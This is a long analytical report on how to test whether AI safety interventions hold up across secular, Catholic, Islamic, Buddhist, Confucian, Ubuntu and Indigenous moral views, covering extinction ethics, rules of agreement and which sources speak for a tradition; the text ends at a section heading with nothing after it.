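# Religious and Non-Western Moral Traditions in Judging Whether AI Safety Interventions Are Robust

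## Robust AI safety interventions and the moral traditions usually left out

An AI safety intervention is an action meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. One example is research on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims and values that people want them to have, and another would be a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful systems. Advocates usually defend such measures by pointing to the catastrophes they could prevent. This defence rests on moral premises about how bad those catastrophes would be and what one may do to prevent them, and people disagree about both. An intervention is robust if it passes a stated rule of agreement across a stated set of moral views. Loosely, it looks good, or at least not bad, on every view in the set. Whether any intervention passes depends on which views are in the set, and philosophers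 have mostly included secular Western ones. Adding Catholic, Islamic, Buddhist, Confucian, Ubuntu and indigenous thought might confirm their results or overturn them.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk here means the chance that humanity dies out because of AI. Existential risk also includes the chance of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples in which people survive, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to rule the world permanently. Greaves points out that someone who sees nothing especially bad in extinction may still dread permanent tyranny. Anyone who tests an intervention therefore has to state which risk it reduces.

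The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars. It could advance dangerous fields such as bioscience faster than governments can regulate them. Or people could lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability that is indifferent to their survival, which is the most direct path to extinction. The review cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. These are subjective judgements about an unprecedented event.

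The broader term, existential risk, also contains a value judgement. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" future development. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics who object that Bostrom's own pictures of a desirable future owe much to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, and that most people alive today would probably not share them. A Muslim jurist and a transhumanist could both want to reduce existential risk but have quite different futures in mind.

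### Where moral views part over extinction

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) maps the disagreement by separating Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because of everything that then never happens. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

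*How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in A and none in B. Equivalence theorists judge the two catastrophes equally bad. Further-loss theorists think the one in B is far worse, and pro-extinctionists think it is better.

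Secular tests of AI safety interventions can start from four baseline views.

- On the total utilitarian view, the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare, so extinction is enormously bad because it forfeits the welfare of everyone who would have lived later.
- On the person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so extinction wrongs the people it kills but the absence of later generations harms no one.
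- On the suffering-focused view, preventing suffering takes strong priority over creating happiness, so a painful extinction is bad while the empty world after it may be no loss, or even a gain.
- On the pro-successor view, an artificial mind may rightly take humanity's place, so extinction is a great loss only if no worthwhile successor follows.

The first is a further-loss view and the second is an equivalence view. Suffering-focused views often count as pro-extinctionist in Torres's sense, since their holders may rank an empty world above an inhabited one, though this ranking is not a plan of action. Commenters on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on an effective altruism forum, replied that most suffering-focused thinkers oppose causing extinction, and that conflict and careless AI development raise the risk of both vast suffering and extinction.

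The pro-successor view is harder to classify because the answer depends on what "humanity" means. Greaves argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if the new species has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Some philosophers go further and define "human" to include non-biological descendants. Under that definition, a successor could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Torres concludes that two people who both want to avoid human extinction may agree only in words. The same worry motivates Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, which ties the case for preventing extinction to what people value in humans. In what follows, "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, and a successor is an artificial mind that takes its place.

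With the word fixed, the baseline views give different judgements on three ways in which humanity might end:

| Baseline view | AI kills everyone and nothing follows | Everyone freely stops having children | Humans die out peacefully and thriving successors follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Very bad | Very bad, if future lives would have been good | Good or bad, depending on the successors' total welfare |
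| Person-affecting | Very bad | Neither | Neither |
| Suffering-focused | Bad for the dying; perhaps better afterwards | Neither, or good | Depends on how much the successors suffer |
| Pro-successor | Very bad | Bad | Good |

In the middle case, Torres imagines a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, persuading people by honest argument that having children is wrong. Humanity then dies out over about 120 years. Nobody dies early or is coerced, so any remaining objection must concern the loss of humanity itself.

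These four do not exhaust secular ethics, so a test that used only them would be narrow even if religion were set aside. For example, the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Torres counts among the further-loss theorists, argued that we have a duty to preserve humanity because only humans are capable of moral responsibility. His argument does not depend on adding up welfare.

### How one intervention gets several signs

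An intervention's sign on a moral view is plus if that view counts it as good, minus if bad, and zero if neither. Signs can differ between views even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose governments agree to a long halt in developing superintelligence, and the halt lowers extinction risk.

A total utilitarian who expects the future to be good has an easy decision. A delay of some decades costs little when set against all later generations, so even a small cut in the risk justifies it. For people now alive the sum looks different, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works it out. Assume that people have on average 40 years left to live. Assume too that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of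 killing everybody at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

and that is true of any *x* below about 97%.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. If the gain were only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40 and the acceptable risk would drop to about a third. The 97% also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom's models allow safety research to progress during a delay, waiting is often the best choice, usually for less than a decade, and never launching is best if the risk is extreme and research does nothing to lower it. So on the person-affecting view, a short pause can earn a plus where a permanent ban earns a minus. Bostrom presents this view as one of several perspectives. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the exclusive concern with people alive today very uncharacteristic of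 Bostrom, whose earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that the fate of future generations should dominate present priorities.

On the other two baseline views, it is less clear whether a halt would be good or bad. It might preserve a civilisation that later spreads suffering through space, or prevent a reckless AI from doing so. It delays any successors but may also make them more likely to be worth having.

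### Why people look for robust interventions

Someone who must act without knowing which of these views is right faces what philosophers call moral uncertainty. A medical case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes from Frank Jackson shows the appeal of robustness. Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If the cure is worth 100, death −100 and relief 90, then B and C each have an expected value of 0, against 90 for A. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. A robust intervention resembles drug A in that it is not a disaster on any moral view, though it may not be the best option on any of them.

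The analogy is imperfect because Jill could put all the outcomes on a single scale, whereas there is no agreed scale for comparing a total utilitarian's lost generations with the lost years of people now alive. The Encyclopedia's entry treats it as an open question how, if at all, the usual theory of expected value extends to uncertainty about morality itself. A robustness test avoids the problem by using only whether each moral view judges an intervention positive or negative. The rule of agreement then determines how many negative judgments an intervention can receive and still count as robust.

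Judging an intervention only by whether each moral view counts it as good or bad leaves out the size of the stakes. A view that finds it slightly bad can therefore block it, even if it matters more than anything else on another view. The method probably also favours modest measures with near-term benefits, since moral views differ most about the far future. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) noted the hope that philosophers could draw robust lessons despite moral disagreement, but argued that they had so far done so too simplistically.

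*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues, more radically, that nobody knows whether such work does good or harm overall, because it could prevent extinction or help perpetuate astronomical suffering, and there are no reliable probabilities for either. Part of this doubt is about facts, and adding moral views to the test will not resolve that part. Someone scoring an intervention can only state its assumed effect on the risk, hold that assumption fixed and vary the moral views.

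### The six traditions

In 2020, 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* describes religious perspectives as "largely absent from strategic AI discussions". The institute campaigns on AI and recruits religious leaders, so it has an interest in making this claim, but Bostrom's paper supports the claim. The paper lists theology among "arcane" considerations, alongside digital minds with moral status, and leaves them all for later work.

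Catholic teaching is the doctrine of the Church under the pope, set out in papal letters and in documents from councils and Vatican offices. InfoVaticana's *We are 17.8% of the world population* (2026) reports that the Church had just over 1.422 billion members in 2024, or 17.8% of the world's population.

Islamic law and ethics rest on the Qur'an and the recorded example of the Prophet Muhammad, which scholars interpret without a single central authority. There were about 2.0 billion Muslims in 2020, or 25.6% of the world's population.

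Buddhist ethics begins from the Buddha's account of suffering and its causes and extends concern to all sentient beings. Pew Research Center puts the number of Buddhists at 324 million, or 4.1% of the world's population, nearly all of them in Asia and the Pacific.

Confucian ethics goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE) and centres on cultivating character within family and social roles. Pew has no category for it and classes 90% of China's population as religiously unaffiliated, which doesn't measure how many of them live by Confucian norms.

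Ubuntu is a southern African word for an ethic of relational personhood, the idea that someone is or becomes a person through relationships with others. It has no membership to count, and many people who follow it are also Christians or Muslims.

Indigenous thought covers the traditions of many separate peoples, some of whom regard land, animals and ancestors as relatives. Pew groups folk religions with Sikhs, Daoists, Jains and others in a catch-all category that makes up 2.2% of the world's population, but this figure excludes everyone who keeps ancestral obligations and also belongs to a church.

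The three listed traditions with membership figures together cover a little under half of humanity. However, affiliation is poor evidence of what a person believes about AI, and the list omits 1.2 billion Hindus and all Protestant and Orthodox Christians.

Catholic teaching, though itself Western, belongs in a list meant to correct a Western bias because its premises differ from those of the baseline views. All four baseline views rank outcomes by the welfare, suffering or worthwhile minds they contain. Catholic moralists start from a created order and a God-given human nature, and they hold that some acts are wrong whatever good would come of them. They can therefore reject an intervention that all four baseline views favour.

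### Three questions for every tradition

*Would human extinction be wrong, and why?* Torres deals mainly with whether extinction would be good or bad. Religious law and duty-based ethics are at least as concerned with who does wrong, and to whom. The reason matters as much as the answer, because a tradition that condemns extinction only because it forbids killing would not object if humanity freely stopped having children, while one that recognizes a duty to continue the human line would. The answer also shows how far a tradition would support measures that benefit only people not yet born.

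*What grounds human dignity?* Human dignity is a worth that people have regardless of what they can do or produce. It affects which ways of reducing risk are acceptable. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the fear that the threat of extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian government, and Kellis and Torres warn that health professionals with a further-loss view might restrict contraception if a falling population seemed to threaten the species. A firm account of dignity rules out some of these measures, even if they would work. A machine might also one day have dignity if dignity rests on reason, but this is much harder to argue if dignity rests on descent or on a gift from God.

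*Could an artificial mind have moral status?* An artificial mind is an AI system that has, or might have, experiences or moral standing. Something has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. On the pro-successor view, the whole case for replacing humanity depends on artificial minds having moral status. The answer also affects whether ordinary safety measures are morally acceptable. For example, a rule that lets developers delete any system that misbehaves could amount to killing if some machines have moral status, but it wrongs nobody if none do.

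## Fixing the list of interventions and the rule of agreement

Before reading any of the six traditions, a tester has to settle which interventions to score and how much agreement an intervention needs in order to pass. Anyone who leaves these choices until the signs are in can pick the answer. Suppose the four baseline views and the six traditions give two interventions, A and B, the following signs:

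| Intervention | Four baseline views | Six traditions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 plus, 1 zero | 4 plus, 1 zero, 1 minus |
| B | 2 plus, 1 zero, 1 minus | 5 plus, 1 zero |

A tester who has already seen the pluses and minuses could choose a rule of agreement that makes the robust set shrink or one that makes it grow when the traditions are added. If an intervention passes when no view gives it a minus and at least one gives it a plus, A passes on the baseline views but fails once the traditions are added, and B fails both times. The robust set shrinks from one intervention to none. If an intervention passes when at least two-thirds of the views favour it, A passes both times, with 3 of 4 views and then 7 of 10, while B fails with 2 of 4 and then passes with 7 of 10. The set grows from one intervention to two.

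The list can be abused in the same way. Someone could enlarge the set by adding measures that religious leaders already endorse, or shrink it by adding measures that one of the traditions condemns.

### The six test interventions

1. Alignment research. Researchers develop and test methods of alignment. The definition leaves open whose aims and values the AI systems are to pursue.
2. Binding limits on, or a pause in, building superintelligence. Governments enforce the limits until developers can show that they are able to control such a system. A permanent ban would be a different intervention, since the person-affecting view can favour a short pause and reject a ban.
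3. Human control over lethal and nuclear weapons. A person, never an AI system alone, makes each decision to kill or to launch. The weapons themselves remain.
4. Limits on the concentration of AI power. Laws stop any company, government or small group from using AI to gain power that nobody else can check.
5. Research into and protection of AI welfare. Researchers investigate whether AI systems can have experiences, and developers protect systems that might, to a degree that fits the evidence.
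6. A policy against building successors. Governments forbid anyone to build an artificial mind for the purpose of taking humanity's place. Other artificial minds remain legal.

This report deliberately defines alignment research narrowly. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers define the term in very different ways, if they define it at all. Their own definition includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups' values. Under that definition, someone could reject alignment research simply because the wrong group's values might win. The narrower definition keeps that dispute out of the sign, but it also means that a plus for intervention 1 is not evidence that a tradition accepts the values developers actually choose.

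*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) describes two dangers that Intervention 3 covers. Automated targeting could violate human rights and the laws of war, and automated responses could escalate a conflict faster than people can judge what is happening. Because each country might still gain a military advantage from such systems, the paper argues that international agreement matters more here than in areas like healthcare, where cultures may reasonably adopt different standards.

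The tester must decide how finely to divide the list, a problem that also arises in political philosophers' debates about law. *Public Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Gerald Gaus's proposal to judge laws separately unless they interact strongly. A smoking ban and a corn subsidy, for instance, need separate justifications. The tester can likewise judge most of the six interventions separately. Interventions 2 and 6 overlap, however, because a halt to superintelligence would also prevent the most capable successors. If both pass, the tester should not count them as two independent findings. Intervention 5 combines research with protection, and a tradition might welcome one and reject the other. In that case, the tester scores the package as it stands and records the split.

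The tester assigns every sign by comparing a world with the intervention to the same world without it. The tester assumes throughout that interventions 1, 2 and 3 reduce the risk of extinction, 4 the risk of permanent tyranny, 5 the risk that artificial minds are mistreated, and 6 the risk that humanity is replaced.

### Unanimity

Write *V* for the set of views and *R*(*V*) for the set of interventions that pass. Under the strict form of the unanimity rule, an intervention *a* is in *R*(*V*) only if every view in *V* gives it a plus. Adding a further view *w* can then only shrink the set or leave it unchanged:

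*R*(*V* ∪ {*w*}) ⊆ *R*(*V*).

The proof takes two lines.

- If *a* is in *R*(*V* ∪ {*w*}), then every view in *V* ∪ {*w*} gives *a* a plus.
- Every view in *V* is also in *V* ∪ {*w*}, so every view in *V* gives *a* a plus, and *a* is in *R*(*V*).

An intervention that satisfies everyone in a larger group also satisfies everyone in any smaller group within it. We therefore know, without reading the Qur'an or the Analects, that adding traditions under the strict rule cannot enlarge the set of interventions that pass. We still have to find out which interventions drop out.

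The strict rule resembles the central principle of *Public Justification*, that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Critics object that hardly any law survives when people may reject laws for many different reasons. Gaus replied that people usually rank an imperfect rule above no rule. The same reasoning applies to scoring interventions. A pacifist who wants to abolish nuclear weapons can still give intervention 3 a plus, because human control over the weapons is better than automated control. If the tester instead compared each intervention with what a view considers ideal, almost nothing would pass.

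The milder form of the rule requires no minus and at least one plus. Adding views can't remove a minus that an old view gave, so an intervention can enter the set only if every old view gives it a zero and a new view gives it a plus. The pro-successor view presumably gives intervention 6 a minus, so no amount of religious support could bring that policy back.

Zeros are rarer than they may seem, because on the total utilitarian view any change in total welfare makes an action better or worse. The tester therefore has to define a zero in advance, for example as an effect too small or too uncertain to have a clear direction. A broader definition leaves more room for new entries. But all six interventions concern catastrophe, tyranny or suffering, and it is hard to imagine four baseline views being indifferent to any of them. For this list, the milder rule will probably give much the same results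 as the strict one.

### Thresholds

Under a threshold rule, an intervention passes if the share of views in favour reaches a set level. If *p* of *n* views favour it and the threshold is *t*, it passes when

*p*/*n* ≥ *t*.

Let *t* be two-thirds. An intervention with 3 of 5 views in favour has 60% and fails. One more favourable view makes it 4 of 6, which is exactly two-thirds, so it passes. If a seventh view is then unfavourable, the share falls to 4 of 7, or 57%, and the intervention fails again. If every view counts, the new share lies between the share among the old views and the share among the added ones. The traditions therefore raise an intervention's share if they favour it at a higher rate than the baseline views do.

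With four baseline views and six traditions, the two-thirds rule requires 3 of 4 at the start and 7 of 10 afterwards.

| Baseline views in favour | Result on baseline views alone | Traditions needed to pass with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Passes | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | Passes | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | Fails | 5 of 6 |
| 1 | Fails | 6 of 6 |
| 0 | Fails | Cannot pass |

The choice of threshold can change the result when views are added. Thresholds of 60%, two-thirds and 75% all require 3 of the 4 baseline views, but with ten views they require 6, 7 and 8. Interventions A and B both ended with 7, so at 75% both would have failed, and the set would have shrunk from one to none instead of growing to two. McKinlay and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they counted a paper towards a theme only if at least 10% of its coded passages concerned that theme. They admitted that the figure was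 arbitrary, tried others between 5% and 20%, and found little difference. A tester should likewise commit to one threshold and report the results for neighbouring ones.

Whatever its level, a threshold rule doesn't distinguish a zero from a minus, so an intervention can pass with seven mild pluses even if it is an atrocity according to the other three views. The result also depends on how the tester divides traditions into views. If Theravada and Mahayana Buddhism each had a vote, Buddhist ethics would count twice, whereas under unanimity a second view with the same sign makes no difference.

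### Weighted averages

A third kind of rule uses the size of each judgement as well as its direction. The tester gives view *v* a weight *w*ᵥ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and records how good or bad the intervention is on that view as a number *x*ᵥ. The intervention passes if

Σ *w*ᵥ*x*ᵥ > 0.

With averaging, as with a threshold, adding views can enlarge or shrink the set of interventions that pass. If two equally weighted views score an intervention at +2 and −3, the average is −0.5 and it fails, but a third view at +4 raises the average to +1 and it passes. If the first two scores are +3 and −2, the average is +0.5 and the intervention passes, but a third view at −4 lowers the average to −1 and it fails. Averaging differs from a threshold in that one view can outweigh all the others. For example, nine views at +1 and one at −10 average −0.1.

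Philosophers developed this method for people facing moral uncertainty, weighting each theory by the person's confidence in it. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) illustrates it with a lottery winner who has 40% confidence in an impartial morality and 60% in one that puts family first. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives is worth 10. On the family theory, the values are 40 and 60. The charity scores 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and the relatives score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, so the winner should give to the charity, despite thinking the family theory more likely to be true.

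The lack of a shared scale can reverse this answer. If we multiply the family theory's numbers by 100, its ranking and the relative sizes of its differences stay the same, but the charity now scores 2,800 and the relatives 3,604. Makins calls this the scale problem. A related problem, swamping, arises when a theory the person thinks is almost certainly false determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty*, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord reply that high stakes should count for more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere, and until calculations ruled this out, nobody would have thought it a mistake to let that possibility dominate the decision. This is a fair answer, but only for someone whose numbers are already on a common scale.

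Religious traditions pose an even more basic obstacle to using a weighted average. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments contain no measure of how bad each violation is, or even a ranking of them, so a tester would have to invent the numbers. Makins's own remedy is to ask how much the person deciding would want an option if a given theory were true. An individual can do that, but a tester who did so would be replacing a tradition's judgement with personal preferences. MacAskill and colleagues also hold that the right method depends on whether the moral theories supply only rankings or comparable amounts as well. Where traditions supply little more than a plus or a minus, a rule that uses only signs fits better.

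### When a tradition is silent

A tradition is silent on an intervention if it has no stated verdict and no scholar has derived one from its principles. Silence differs from a zero, which is a judgement. The tester can count silence as a zero, as a minus, or as an abstention, which removes the view from the count for that intervention. Suppose six views favour an intervention and the other four are silent. For the weighted average, suppose also that all views have equal weight and that a plus, a zero and a minus are worth +1, 0 and −1.

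| Rule | Silence as abstention | Silence as zero | Silence as minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Unanimity, milder form | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds threshold | Passes (6 of 6) | Fails (6 of 10) | Fails (6 of 10) |
| Weighted average | Passes (+1) | Passes (+0.6) | Passes (+0.2) |

When an intervention is coercive, there is a case for the strictest rule, under which one person with no reason for or against it is enough to block it. This follows from the principle in *Public Justification* that a law needs everyone to have sufficient reason to endorse it. The rule might suit a binding pause, but if it were applied to research that coerces nobody, people could block the research simply because they knew too little about it to have a reason either way.

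Treating silence as abstention seems fairer, but it can make agreement look wider than it is. Two pluses and eight silences would count as 100% support. If all six traditions were silent, the enlarged test would repeat the baseline result. The tester should therefore publish the number of verdicts with every pass.

The main rule for the six interventions is the milder form of unanimity, and the two-thirds threshold is a second test. Strict unanimity is unsuitable because it cannot register growth, and a weighted average is unsuitable because it needs numbers that most traditions do not supply. Silence counts as abstention. The tester then repeats the count with silence as a zero and again as a minus, and marks each intervention whose result changes.

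### New views and new options

So far the list of interventions has stayed the same while the set of views has grown, but considering a tradition can also add a new option to the list. Suppose a tradition's scholars reject legal protection for AI systems but do not object to studying whether they suffer. Intervention 5 then gets a minus, but a version limited to research might pass under every view.

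Diplomacy over autonomous weapons is a parallel case, though it involves states rather than moral traditions. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 28 countries supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them. A treaty that banned only their use could have kept Chinese support that a complete ban would have lost.

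The proof about strict unanimity holds only for a fixed list of interventions. Adding a redesigned intervention can raise the number that pass even under that rule, although no view's verdict on the existing ones has changed. A tester who adds views and redesigns together might report that including the traditions enlarged the set of passing interventions when the redesign did. To avoid this, the tester keeps the original on the score sheet as a failure and gives the redesign its own line, say 5b, scored on all ten views. If 5b passes on the baseline views alone, the tradition contributed a good idea, but including that tradition among the views did not enlarge the set. Secular philosophers should get the same chance to propose redesigns, or the comparison will partly measure who tried harder.

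Some scholars would object to starting from a fixed list. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, argues that work on AI ethics treats cultures as differences to manage, and that shared values emerge through exchange between them. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, similarly discusses an approach in which people find common ground through continuing dialogue instead of assuming it. On this view, the test only lets traditions judge options that others chose. The objection is reasonable, since the six interventions use the categories of AI safety research. But if the options and the views changed together, nobody could tell which change had produced the result. Scoring the fixed list first and inviting redesigns afterwards partly meets the objection.

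### Agreement for different reasons

People can give an intervention the same sign for different reasons. The American philosopher John Rawls called support for the same policy or principle on different moral grounds an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could be stable when its citizens would never all hold the same religion or philosophy. In his main example, three groups support the same principles of justice. The first is religious, and its account of faith leads to toleration. The second follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider doctrine behind its support and thinks that the political values involved normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

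Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits each side's interests. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep supporting the principle even if it became dominant.

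A plus or minus sign does not show this difference. One government might back a pause in building superintelligence because it fears that a rival will get there first, and another because it thinks gambling with everyone's lives is wrong. Both count as a plus, but the first government may drop its support once it takes the lead. The tester should therefore record the reason for each sign and ask whether the support would survive a change in who holds power. Coeckelbergh suggests that where moral dialogue fails, states could still accept a minimal contract on AI for the sake of survival and peace. This would be closer to what Rawls calls a *modus vivendi*. It could still be worth having, but it would be weak evidence of moral robustness.

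Rawls applied the idea of overlapping consensus to the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy, and scholars of cross-cultural AI ethics have since extended it to single policies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that agreement on practical norms may matter more than agreement on fundamental values. They linked overlapping consensus to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it, and noted that the treaty banning nuclear weapons would have been impossible without such agreement. They also cited the philosopher Charles Taylor's observation that Buddhism and Western philosophy differ greatly over the importance of the individual human agent, yet both seem able to support the same human rights.

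The main criticism is that norms acceptable to everyone may have too little content to guide action. Wong raised it in 2009 against earlier work on information ethics. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is more robust if several philosophies each justify it on substantial grounds. They agreed with Wong that a consensus with little moral content would be worrying.

Much of the later work looks to human rights for the overlap between traditions. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) cites evidence of support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes that countries agree on basic protections while each justifies them in its own way. Younas examined a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles and found recurring themes such as fairness, transparency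 and human dignity.

However, agreement on a word is weaker than agreement on a policy. Coeckelbergh cites critics who point out that people have appealed to dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warn that cultures may rank and interpret the same principles differently. The six interventions reduce this ambiguity because each describes an action by a government, developer or researcher. Human rights are more useful for some of them than for others, since they bear directly on autonomous weapons but offer little guidance on the welfare of artificial minds.

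Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, warned that malicious actors can invoke local culture to dismiss a value such as privacy or to justify violating it. Wong still thought that a human rights approach has to take cultural values into account, for both philosophical and practical reasons. So when a government attributes a minus to its people's tradition, a tester cannot yet take it as that tradition's verdict, and the same caution applies to a convenient plus.

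## Deciding who speaks for a tradition

Popes, panels of jurists, lone academics and campaign groups, like governments, claim to report a religious tradition's views on AI. A tester who treats these sources as equally authoritative can reach almost any verdict by choosing among them. To get a usable verdict, the tester first identifies the source and whom it binds, then labels the verdict as stated, derived or silent, and records any serious dissent within the tradition.

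### Ranking the sources

Scripture and classical texts outrank everything written since. But the Qur'an and the Analects don't mention AI, so someone has to apply them to it. The list below ranks the sources that do this by how binding their conclusions are on other adherents.

1. A formal teaching document from an office that adherents must follow, such as a papal encyclical.
2. A lesser document from the same office, such as a note from Vatican departments.
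3. A resolution that qualified jurists reach together.
4. A position paper in which members of a community speak for themselves.
5. A paper by an individual scholar working within the tradition.
6. A philosopher's reconstruction, which builds a systematic theory out of the tradition's values.

The ranking works only within a tradition, since a pope has no authority over Muslims and a council of jurists has none over Catholics.

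The Catholic Church has set out in writing how much authority its different teachings carry. According to the Vatican's *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, Catholics owe the assent of faith to whatever the Church infallibly declares that God has revealed. They must also firmly hold other truths that are closely connected with revelation and that the Church teaches definitively. Teaching that is not definitive calls for a "religious submission of will and intellect". The Church may also intervene in open questions that mix solid principles with conjecture, and *Donum Veritatis* admits that these interventions can be deficient.

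*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, is part of the pope's ordinary teaching, which Catholics should receive with "religious assent", as Ascension Press' *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo's First Encyclical* explains. Leo also addresses other Christians and all people of goodwill, but they have no such obligation. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, ranks lower. Two Vatican departments wrote it, chiefly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication, and under *Donum Veritatis* the pope's express approval gives a document from the doctrinal department a share in his ordinary teaching authority. *AI and the Vatican* points out that, unlike many of that department's notes, this one neither corrects errors nor reaffirms contested truths. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*,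 a commentary on the encyclical, calls the step from the note to the encyclical a leap in authority. If the two documents disagreed about an intervention, the encyclical would determine whether the Catholic judgment counts for or against it.

Statements in the same document can carry different weight. *Donum Veritatis* tells theologians to consider the kind of document a teaching appears in, how insistently the Church repeats it and how it is worded. All six interventions are practical measures, so a pope who backed one would be relying partly on predictions about technology and politics. A Catholic could accept everything the pope teaches about human dignity and still doubt those predictions. The tester should therefore note whether a sign rests on a principle or on a practical judgement. *Donum Veritatis* does, however, warn against inferring from particular mistakes that the Church's practical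 judgements are habitually wrong.

In Islam, a mufti, a scholar qualified in religious law, gives formal opinions called fatwas. *Iftā* (2006) is a resolution on how muftis should do this, issued by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an alliance of 57 states. The resolution holds that a fatwa is not legally binding but becomes religiously binding once there is proof that it is valid. It adds that most fatwas in the media suit only the person who asked for them, and that jurists must rule collectively on complex modern questions. The Academy's own ruling on AI is collective in this sense and so outranks one mufti's opinion, although the Academy asks other scholars only to take such resolutions into consideration. The ruling may have more influence than its formal authority suggests, since Khan's *Collective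 Ijtihad*, a review of Hossam Sabry Othman's book of the same name, notes that Muslims trust jurists enough for non-binding fatwas to shape what they think.

Individual scholars then interpret the rulings. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam*, by Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, analyses the session at which the Academy discussed AI. A paper like this can clarify an ambiguous clause in a ruling, but it cannot turn a permission into a prohibition or a prohibition into a permission.

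The *Indigenous protocol and artificial intelligence position paper* has a different kind of authority because its contributors were speaking for themselves. It grew out of two workshops and 20 months of discussion among people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific, nearly all of them Indigenous. However, the paper binds nobody, and its contributors say they do not aim to provide a unified voice.

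Thaddeus Metz's influential theory of Ubuntu is a reconstruction. The philosopher Anthony Oyowe explains that Metz was looking for a justified moral principle faithful to sub-Saharan values, rather than a description of the morality that prevails among Africans. The result is more precise than everyday Ubuntu, which makes it easy to score and easy to trust too much. Oyowe thinks it gives community too low a place and drifts towards liberalism. Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, argues that if ubuntu is a virtue, Metz's method cannot be used to determine whether it is one basic virtue among several, the single basic virtue or virtue as a whole. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz refuses to ground morality in metaphysics but does so anyway when explaining why persons have moral status. This last dispute bears directly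 on the moral status of artificial minds. A tester who uses the theory should attribute the resulting sign to Metz's version of Ubuntu.

### Stated, derived or silent

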